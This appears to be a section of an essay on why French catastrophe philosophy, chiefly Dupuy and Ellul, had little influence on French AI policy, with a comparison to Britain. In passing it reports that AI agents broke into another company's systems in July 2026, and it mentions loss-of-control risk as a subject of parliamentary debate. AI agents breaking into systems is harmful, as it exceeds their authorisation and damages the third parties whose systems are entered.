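The digital ethics committee was a better channel for Dupuy's ideas. Villani had proposed one modelled on the national bioethics committee of 1983, and the government started a pilot at the end of 2019. Alexei Grinbaum, Dupuy's co-author, sat on it and helped to write its opinions on chatbots and generative AI. This is the clearest case of a member of Dupuy's circle working on AI for the French state. However, the committee only advises, and Grinbaum's work on AI makes little use of enlightened doomsaying.

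Alombert has been a member of the Conseil national du numérique, like Stiegler before her. In June 2026 she debated AI with Henri Verdier, whom Villani's mission had consulted when he was the state's chief data officer. Verdier placed her books in the great French tradition of philosophy of science and technique, then asked whether anyone still needed that tradition. She answered by citing Plato on writing, then discussed the psychic and political risks of AI. Verdier had asked what AI does to human beings, and neither his question nor her answer dealt much with machines that escape control.

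Ellul has more readers outside government. The president of the Semaines sociales de France, a Catholic forum on social questions, opened its 2025 meeting on AI by naming the pope and Ellul as guides, according to Semaines sociales de France's *La révolution de l'IA* (2026). In July 2026 the Institut Agro, a public agronomy school, put *Le Bluff technologique* on a reading list about generative AI that also contained European Commission guidelines, though the list does not set policy.

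### Peter Thiel at the Institut de France

Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded Palantir, has been lecturing on the Antichrist. The Académie des sciences morales et politiques, one of the five academies of the Institut de France, invited him to a closed meeting in Paris on 26 January 2026. The conservative philosopher Chantal Delsol arranged the invitation, according to Ground News' *Peter Thiel Comes to Paris to Speak About the Antichrist*, and opponents called a protest outside. Lichtenberg (2026) confirmed in *Fortune* the following week that Thiel had spoken, citing *Le Monde* and *Politico*.

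Thiel's audience was a working group on the future of democracy, chaired by the former minister Hervé Gaymard. It had previously heard 25 people, all French and mainly legal scholars, political scientists and historians, according to *Le Monde*'s *Peter Thiel comes to Paris to speak about the Antichrist*. Even the chancellor of the Institut learned of the visit only at the last minute. So the invitation was an exception arranged by a few members, and it doesn't show that the academy as a whole was interested in apocalyptic ideas.

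But the academy has close ties to policymakers. It received Aghion, the co-chair of the AI commission, as a new member on 5 January (Académie des sciences morales et politiques, *Lettre d'information n° 932*, 2026). The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, spoke there two weeks later (*Lettre d'information n° 934*, 2026).

Thiel's teaching is almost the reverse of enlightened doomsaying. According to Fortune (2026), his Antichrist is an attractive figure who promises peace, establishes uniform regulations across the world, and appeals to existential risks, including AI, to justify sweeping power. A minister who believed a warning like Dupuy's and acted on it could look to Thiel like the Antichrist's helper. Thiel has a serious point, close to Foessel's worry about catastrophism. But he also invests in technology, and his theory casts suspicion on the people who want to regulate it.

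Dupuy and Thiel have more in common than this suggests. Both admire René Girard, the French theorist of imitation and violence who taught at Stanford, and Dupuy took his first idea of a catastrophe without end from Girard's account of the modern world. In the 2022 essay, four years before the Paris lecture, Dupuy called Thiel one of the most perceptive analysts of financial crises and described his approach as that of a "catastrophiste éclairé" who, unlike the philosopher, tests his reasoning with his own investments. Whether Thiel reads Girard faithfully is disputed. A former student and friend of Girard's argues in Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* that the American right has misappropriated Girard.

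The lecture is therefore weak evidence that French elites are open to the tradition. It does weaken the explanation that they neglect Dupuy because apocalyptic or religious language is enough to exclude a speaker. A rich and famous man was able to talk about the Antichrist at the Institut, though most of the audience may have come out of curiosity.

When the academy discussed AI itself in the summer of 2026, it focused on other subjects. Its guest, Olivier Dellenbach, argued that the main issue was more political and moral than technological, according to the Académie des sciences morales et politiques' *Lettre d'information n° 951* (2026). He meant that France should secure its technological sovereignty, share the gains in productivity, train workers and protect democracy. Aghion and Jean-Claude Trichet, a former head of the European Central Bank, questioned him.

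### After the summer of 2026

Parliament's science office, OPECST, had begun to revise its view of how fast AI was advancing before the incidents of that summer. About three years after the release of ChatGPT, it held a new meeting on AI because some advances were arriving faster than it had imagined. Its members heard of a "third revolution", in which models of the physical world might overtake or even replace language models. This was a noticeable change from 2024, when Narassiguin had called superhuman AI distant, but it concerned the pace of progress and not the danger.

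It is not clear that official language has changed much since AI agents broke into another company's systems in July. The best sign of change so far comes from Public Sénat, the Senate's television channel. Jourdin (2026), in *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »*, reports that on 4 December the channel broadcast an interview that began by asking whether AI could escape its creators. The guest, Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at Sorbonne University whom Villani's mission had heard in 2018, warned of major risks if nobody puts safeguards in place. The question has gained some respectability since 2018, when it appeared in Villani's report as a joke in a short story, but it was journalists, not senators, who chose to ask it.

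French policy would really shift if ministers or their advisers published a text that treated loss of control as something France has to prepare for, perhaps with a tested way to shut systems down or a power to delay a release. Such a text may need more time. Villani's mission and the AI commission each took about six months. At that pace, a commission that started in September, after the break-in, would report in the spring of 2027, during a presidential election. The science office could move sooner, and any new report from it would be easy to compare with what its members said in November 2024.

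## Explanations for the tradition's small influence

People who ask why Dupuy and Ellul had so little influence on French AI policy are usually asking both why officials thought AI catastrophe far-fetched and why they made no use of the French philosophers of catastrophe. The two questions can have different answers. A minister could fear a runaway AI because of something Geoffrey Hinton said, without having read Dupuy. A senator could quote Ellul to argue that talk of runaway machines is a distraction, as some of Ellul's French readers do.

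The evidence also varies in quality. A cause is documented if officials recorded their reason or whose opinion they relied on, though the recorded reason may not be the real one. An explanation that merely fits the facts is a guess, and several guesses can fit the same facts.

### A philosophy made for other disasters

Dupuy, Jonas and Anders wrote about bombs, reactors and the environment, so the people drafting AI policy may not have thought of them. If that explains the tradition's small influence, it should have influenced nuclear and environmental policy much more than AI policy.

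The tradition did reach policymakers to some extent. Jonas influenced the precautionary principle, and the nuclear safety authority made Dupuy the first chair of its ethics committee. According to *Time and catastrophe*, Dupuy also spent a long time advising the state bodies that regulate scientific and technological industries. He seems not to have had a comparable job in AI, and his own books directed officials' attention to other subjects. The six titles in the reading list after his 2009 contribution to a CNRS history review are on panic, enlightened doomsaying, evil, tsunamis, Chernobyl and the sacred.

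But the tradition's authors did write about computers. Computers are central to Ellul's 1977 book, and Dupuy wrote about cybernetics, crime prediction and Big Data. Moving from ecology to AI is also easy. In *Anthropocène et risque existentiel*, a course for students at Bordeaux, Vanderlinden asks them to imagine a meteorite destroying the Earth, and then a misaligned AI taking power over their lives.

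The tradition also had modest influence outside AI. Lawmakers adopted only a small part of what Jonas proposed, and Dupuy thought the result useless against extreme events. Dupuy's 1998 report on nuclear deterrence had no visible effect on French doctrine. So the tradition's small influence on AI partly reflects its limited influence in general.

### Outsiders and insiders

If French officials listen only to people from their own circles, thinkers with more access to them should have more influence. Ellul fits this pattern, since he stayed in Bordeaux and kept to local causes. Officials also had little reason to consult him, because he thought their choices made hardly any difference.

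Dupuy and Bernard Stiegler do not fit an explanation based on elite credentials. Dupuy attended elite schools, belonged to an elite state corps and sat on state committees, but AI officials ignored him. Stiegler took up philosophy in prison, while serving five years for armed robbery, and later sat on the state's digital council. He is also the French critic of technique whose ideas most probably influenced the 2018 AI strategy.

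The narrower claim that Dupuy had connections in the wrong policy areas is more plausible. He knew the people who regulated reactors and mines, but AI policy went to mathematicians, economists, computer scientists and the staff of the digital council, who had their own contacts.

Even so, one of parliament's scientific advisers once worked at the CREA, the research centre that Dupuy founded. Daniel Andler, a mathematician turned philosopher, sits on the scientific council of OPECST, parliament's science office. But he doesn't share Dupuy's interest in catastrophe, at least where AI is concerned. According to a review of his book in Revue Politique et Parlementaire, he doubts that human-level AI is near and thinks that alarm about it often hides more concrete dangers, such as lost jobs and surveillance.

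### Heirs with other worries

Andler's case suggests that people who knew this literature may have reached officials but talked about other subjects, which would be a better explanation than exclusion. The record fits this well. Stiegler talked about work, Alombert talks about minds, and Grinbaum, Dupuy's co-author, helped to write opinions on chatbots in which enlightened doomsaying plays little part.

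Alombert told La Grande Conversation that asking whether an algorithm is stupid or intelligent makes as little sense as asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. She thinks comparisons between people and machines often take the politics out of the discussion. Someone who starts from these views will rarely ask whether an AI system might outwit the people in charge of it.

Officials took up this sort of worry readily enough. The one harm that OPECST's rapporteurs called irreversible in their 2024 summary was the effect of screens and AI on small children's minds.

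The tradition had better advocates in ecology than in AI policy. Dominique Bourg, a philosopher who had written about Jonas, sat on the commission that prepared the Charter for the Environment, and Yves Cochet predicted societal collapse after serving as environment minister. AI policy had nobody comparable who drew on the French tradition and also feared for human survival.

Some people did bring the warning itself to French policymakers. Villani's mission heard Stuart Russell in 2018. On 2 April 2026 Arthur Grimonpont of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA testified at a hearing on the future of AI. According to the minutes, OPECST's *Où va l'IA ?* (2026), he went through the four risks that count as systemic under the European AI regulation: manipulation, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and advanced models that develop worrying abilities and tendencies. The European code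 of practice calls this last risk loss of control. He also said that some biosecurity experts believed current AI had already made an artificial pandemic five times more likely.

The heirs' silence can explain why officials never encountered Dupuy's argument, but not why they set the danger aside. Officials' priorities may also partly explain which philosophers they heard from, since officials interested in jobs and schools would naturally have invited philosophers who wrote about those subjects.

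### A way of thinking without an instrument

An official convinced by Dupuy's book would still not know what to put in a decree. If this limited the tradition's influence, we would expect officials to have adopted the ideas that came with a procedure and not the others.

The precautionary principle supports this. It entered the Constitution as a rule about assessing risks and adopting provisional measures, without Jonas's ideas about fear and remorse. Similarly, at the end of January 2025, days before the Paris summit, the government created Inésia, a national institute for evaluating the safety of AI. English-speaking researchers and the British government had already worked out that such a body could test models for dangerous abilities, and France was able to copy the idea without adopting any philosophy.

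Dupuy's work does offer some material for policy. He thinks the near misses of the Cold War may have protected people by keeping them alarmed. French nuclear operators already have to report significant incidents to the safety authority, including many that did no harm. Someone could have combined the two into a fairly inexpensive rule requiring AI companies to report their near misses, and defended it on Dupuy's grounds. Such a rule needed someone to promote it as much as a philosopher to justify it.

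The missing instrument is also only a partial explanation. People can discuss a danger before they know what to do about it, and Villani's team were willing to recommend "de-automating" human work without saying exactly how. If they had lacked only an instrument, they would probably have written a worried paragraph with no recommendation, but they wrote half a sentence and called the idea speculative.

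### Jobs, sovereignty and Mistral

One explanation is that French officials were worried about a different catastrophe, that of missing the AI revolution. If so, we would expect them to have spent their time on money and independence, and any talk of disaster to have been about those subjects.

Anne Bouverot and Philippe Aghion presented the AI commission's conclusions to parliamentarians on 26 March 2024. According to the minutes, OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), Aghion said that France was investing a third as much in AI as the United States, relative to the size of its economy. The state had committed about 3 billion euros over eight years, and the commission wanted 5 billion a year for five years. Aghion expected neither mass unemployment nor automatic growth, and reported a study of French companies in which those that adopted AI created more jobs than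 they cut. Bouverot said that people had noticed some dangers of social networks too late and should not repeat the mistake with AI, but the risks she named were societal and environmental.

Some phrases that AI safety researchers use have a different meaning in French policy debate. Christine Lavarde, who chaired the Senate's delegation for foresight, quoted the commission's warning that France had to rise to the challenge of AI or lose "control of our future". Researchers on existential risk use nearly the same words for humanity losing control to machines, but here they mean France falling behind. In the 2024 summary, OPECST likewise warned that Europe could become a "digital colony", while treating superhuman AI as an uncertain hypothesis. At the April 2026 hearing, Françoise Soulié of Hub France IA, an industry association, spoke of a "kill switch". AI safety researchers use this term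 for a way to turn off a dangerous system, but Soulié meant that someone in the White House might turn off French companies' access to the cloud.

Parliament also investigated this subject. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* (2026) records the head of Mistral testifying to a commission of inquiry into digital dependence and the risks to France's independence. It is the commission's forty-second set of minutes.

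Industrial interest probably shaped at least one decision about safety rules. In November 2023, less than three weeks after signing the Bletchley declaration, which refers to catastrophic harm, France joined Germany and Italy in asking the European Union for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the makers of the most general AI models. Mistral was then seven months old. Cédric O, a former digital minister, was advising the company, held shares in it, and sat on the AI commission alongside Mensch.

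But Mistral can't explain what Villani's team wrote five years before the company existed. Cost doesn't explain much either. Britain set up its first AI safety taskforce with £100 million, about 2% of what the French commission wanted the state to spend on AI in a single year. France could have afforded both a national champion and serious work on loss of control. The industrial explanation accounts for what officials cared about most, but not for why loss of control got almost nothing.

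### Scientists who called the danger imaginary

Officials who can't judge a technical question themselves ask scientists. If sceptical scientists led officials to set the danger aside, their names and arguments should appear in the passages of official texts where officials do so.

OPECST's 2024 summary sets the opinion of Yann LeCun, who sat on the AI commission, against the fear of existential risk. LeCun thinks current AI is very far from surpassing people and still lacks common sense and real autonomy. The table of contents of the full report, on the Sénat's website, has a heading with the words "L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas" ("artificial intelligence does not exist") in quotation marks, not far below another on AI as a traditional theme of science fiction. The words are the title of a popular book by Luc Julia, an engineer who worked on Apple's voice assistant Siri.

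Officials had been consulting Julia for years. In *Questions à Luc Julia* (2019), the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), which advises the government and parliament, questioned him about AI when he was a vice-president at Samsung. In June 2025 he testified to the Senate's economic affairs committee. Thibaut Giraud, the philosopher behind the Monsieur Phi channel, responded with a long video pointing out factual errors in his testimony.

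The most developed argument came from Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist who chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's main public research body, from 2016 to 2021. In *Le Mythe de la singularité* ("the myth of the singularity", 2017), he compared the idea of a runaway superintelligence to ancient religious doctrines and called the technology companies that warn of it arsonists posing as firemen. The argument is attractive to a French intellectual audience, but it is harder to show that any official relied on it.

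Some of the sceptics' reasons were weaker than others. Julia argues, in UTC's *Targeting intelligent AI regulation*, that every AI is a tool for a given task, like Pascal's calculating machine or the abacus, and that an AI that works like a human mind doesn't exist. Villani himself wrote for the Caisse des Dépôts, a state financial institution, that ChatGPT is simply a mathematical formula. Both may be right, but neither point has much bearing on whether AI is dangerous, because a formula that can write and run its own programs can do damage whether or not it thinks as people do.

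LeCun also made a more useful, checkable forecast. He told OPECST's rapporteurs for the 2024 report that progress would slow, as when someone digging hits a layer of granite. Progress had continued by the April 2026 hearing, where Patrick Pérez, who runs the Paris laboratory Kyutai, said that in a year language models had gone from primary school to university level in some fields. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, the national computing institute, said they had gone from student to researcher in mathematics. LeCun still rejects the idea that ever larger language models will lead to superintelligence. At the VivaTech fair in Paris in 2026, he called people who expect this "LLM pilled" and hypnotized, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

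French scientists were not unanimous, either. Gerbeau told the 2026 hearing that AI agents raise many questions about loss of control. Raja Chatila, a roboticist on OPECST's scientific council, noted that people cite human control as the safeguard against AI's errors, and asked whether it would always be possible.

A more serious objection to blaming the scientists comes from Alexandre Sabatou, one of the rapporteurs. He recalled at the same hearing that they had also heard Yoshua Bengio, who thought that human-level AI might come very soon. So in 2024 the rapporteurs knew that LeCun and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, disagreed completely. Their summary set LeCun against Elon Musk instead. Readers will probably side with LeCun over Musk, but they would have to think about a disagreement between LeCun and Bengio.

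The scientists therefore gave officials a respectable reason to dismiss the danger. The officials recorded that reason but left an argument for worrying, which was also respectable and available to them, out of the summary's passage on existential risk.

### An idea from California

One explanation for that omission is that existential risk sounded American to officials. If so, they would probably have associated it with Silicon Valley and its billionaires, and been more willing to listen when a European made the same point.

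The choice of Musk supports this, as does Senator Narassiguin's remark that people who fear extinction often lean towards transhumanism. In the wider debate, NVO blames technology giants for the idea, as Ganascia did in 2017, and LeCun's complaint about hypnotized people was about Silicon Valley. Officials' use of the word "fantasies" fits less well. Stéphane Piednoir, who chairs OPECST, said in 2024 that he wanted the public to know more about AI so that there would be less science fiction and more action. Deputies on the social affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale said they did not want to feed fantasies. But both were talking mainly about jobs, and mass unemployment is not a particularly Californian concern. French officials apparently use the word for any fear about AI that they think excessive.

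The idea is also much less Californian than it seems. Bostrom worked at Oxford, Martin Rees is at Cambridge, and Hinton is a British-born professor in Toronto. Bengio was born in Paris and speaks French, so French officials could hear the warning in their own language from a scientist as distinguished as LeCun.

If officials had rejected the argument about AI risk mainly because it was foreign, Dupuy should have benefited. A senator who found Musk's version vulgar could have used Dupuy's French one, which drew on Bergson and Jonas and contained no transhumanism. Nobody did, which suggests that officials objected more to the conclusion than to its foreign origin, or had never heard of Dupuy's version.

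### Disinhibition

The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz has an explanation that covers far more than AI. In *L'Apocalypse joyeuse* ("the joyful apocalypse", 2012) he argues that dangerous technologies spread in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries even though people saw the danger, complained and went to court. Industry went ahead anyway, through a process he calls disinhibition. The state and its experts mostly converted people's fears into standards, permits and compensation rather than refuting them, and the technology could then spread with its dangers officially under control.

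His example of chemical factories shows how this worked. Under the old monarchy, a town's police could close a workshop if they believed its fumes made people ill. A decree of 1810 moved the decision to the administration, which classified factories by how objectionable they were and authorised them in advance. Neighbours could still sue for damages, but they could hardly get an authorised factory closed, so pollution became a cost that the owner could pay. The government treated gas lighting in a similar way. When Parisians in the 1820s feared that a gasholder in their neighbourhood would explode, the government consulted the Académie des sciences and then issued safety rules, and gas lighting spread.

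Fressoz and Dupuy disagree about why people who know of a danger carry on. Dupuy thinks they don't believe what they know, while Fressoz thinks they do believe it and that institutions make the belief bearable.

If French institutions still work this way, one would expect officials to respond to AI risk by creating an expert body and a standard, and to present both as reasons to go faster. This fairly describes recent years. Gerbeau told the 2026 hearing that two administrations steer Inésia, the secretariat for defence and national security and the directorate for enterprise. The directorate's job is to help French companies grow. Alexis Bacot, who runs its AI projects, said that it supports innovation, promotes AI in companies and implements the European regulation, which should provide a framework of trust "propice à l'adoption" (favourable to adoption), a phrase that closely fits Fressoz's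 argument.

OPECST also tends to soften disagreement. According to the minutes of its fortieth anniversary, published by the Assemblée nationale, a former president called it a "fabrique de consensus", or consensus factory, and said that in some 250 reports it had never given up on finding a text that deputies and senators could adopt together. For the anniversary, it asked the public to choose four controversies for debate, and one was whether AI is a threat. A body that must reach agreement will tend to write that some people fear a risk and others doubt it.

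But none of this is particular to France. Britain and the European Union also set up expert bodies and standards for AI. The theory also fits the earlier years badly, because institutions can't absorb fears they haven't taken up. In 2018 Villani's mission proposed an observatory for AI weapons, as Fressoz would expect, but dismissed the risk of extinction. And some standards do make technology safer. Boilers explode much less often than they did in 1820, so testing dangerous AI models might be both a form of disinhibition and a good idea.

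### Collapse reaches the prime minister

Climate is a test of several of these explanations, because talk of catastrophe did reach the top of government on that subject. *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("how everything can collapse", 2015), by Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens, was a bestseller. Dupuy, a critic of theirs, granted in 2020 that their movement had a notable effect on public opinion. In July 2018 the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, said in a video broadcast with his environment minister, Nicolas Hulot, that the question of how a society avoids collapse preoccupied him.

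Catastrophe was a respectable subject for Philippe as French prime minister, but he cited *Collapse*, by the American geographer Jared Diamond, and did not credit Dupuy.

It is also hard to trace any government decision to the books about collapse. Hulot resigned on live radio eight weeks later because he thought the government was doing too little. In December 2018 the government gave up a planned rise in fuel taxes after weeks of protest by the yellow vests. Emmanuel Macron then set up a citizens' convention on the climate, and parliament passed a climate law in 2021, but the yellow vests, the climate marches and France's existing commitments explain the convention and the law better than any book about collapse. The books may have made voters more receptive to such policies, but this effect is hard to measure.

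Policy did change where the government had numerical targets. France had legal targets for its emissions, and in July 2021 the Conseil d'État ordered the government to take further measures to meet them. The court did not have to decide whether climate change threatened civilisation. This supports the explanation about instruments. But climate policy also had other advantages that had no equivalent for AI in 2018: a UN panel that reported what scientists agreed on, Green politicians in parliament, and the heatwave of 2003, which killed about 15,000 people in France.

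Philippe's record also suggests that a leader can worry about catastrophe in one field without worrying about it in another. He commissioned the Villani report ten months before he spoke of collapse, and in 2026 he proposed revising the precautionary principle.

### Britain, where philosophers got through

In Britain, a different philosophy of catastrophe did reach the government, particularly on AI. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, set up a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. Rees also sat on a House of Lords committee that reported on extreme risks in 2021.

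British ministers began to use these ideas before ChatGPT existed. In September 2021 Boris Johnson quoted Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher of existential risk, in a speech to the United Nations. The same month, the government declared in its national AI strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously. In 2023 Rishi Sunak set up the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, and hosted the Bletchley summit.

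Britain differed from France in several ways. The British philosophers wrote about AI early, so nobody had to adapt their ideas to it. They had donors, and younger colleagues who went into government or wrote briefings for it. Researchers in their circle also made proposals whose costs a civil servant could estimate, such as testing models before release. And Britain's best-known AI scientists were worried about the risk, while France's best-known, LeCun, was not. Hinton and Russell are British, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in London, signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

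Industry differed much less between Britain and France. British governments also wanted their country to lead in AI, and Britain had DeepMind, a more important laboratory than any in France, though Google owned it. So wanting to lead doesn't by itself make a government ignore the risk of losing control of AI.

The comparison between Britain and France has limits. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, and they may have persuaded him more than any philosopher did. The two countries also ended up closer than they began. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in 2024, and in February 2025 Britain renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute and, like the United States, refused to sign the Paris statement. By then France had an institute too, Inésia, created about fifteen months after the British one, though it is a partnership of existing agencies. The British philosophers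 probably gained their country some time, money and expertise, but they did not gain it a binding law on the most powerful models.

### How the explanations rank

Documents support two of the eight explanations. Officials recorded LeCun's doubts when they treated the danger as remote, and the minutes show in detail how much of their attention went to money, jobs and dependence on the United States. The scientists' advice is the slightly stronger explanation, because British governments had much the same ambitions but heard the opposite advice from leading scientists.

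| Explanation, best supported first | What it explains | Standing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical scientists | Why officials dismissed the danger | Documented | Officials had also heard Russell and Bengio |
| Industrial policy | Why officials dismissed the danger | Documented as a priority, not as the reason for dismissal | Britain had similar ambitions |
| Heirs with other worries | Why nobody used Dupuy | Strong guess | Officials chose whom to invite |
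| Made for other disasters | Why nobody used Dupuy | Good guess | Dupuy and Ellul both wrote about computers |
| No policy instrument | Why nobody used Dupuy or Ellul | Good guess | Officials can discuss a danger without a remedy |
| Disinhibition | How officials have handled AI risk recently | Plausible guess | Not specific to France, and a poor fit for 2018 |
| A Californian idea | Why officials dismissed the danger | Weak guess | Should have made Dupuy more attractive |
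| Outsiders | Why nobody used Ellul | Weak guess | Dupuy was an insider |

The two documented causes probably worked together. Officials who wanted France to catch up had good reason to prefer LeCun, who said there was nothing to fear, especially since he was French. Aghion told parliament that LeCun was one of the country's assets. This preference would explain why Bengio's warning had less influence, but no document shows that anyone reasoned this way.

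The guesses about Dupuy would be easier to settle, because researchers could ask the members of Villani's mission and of the AI commission whether anyone suggested inviting him and how the others responded.
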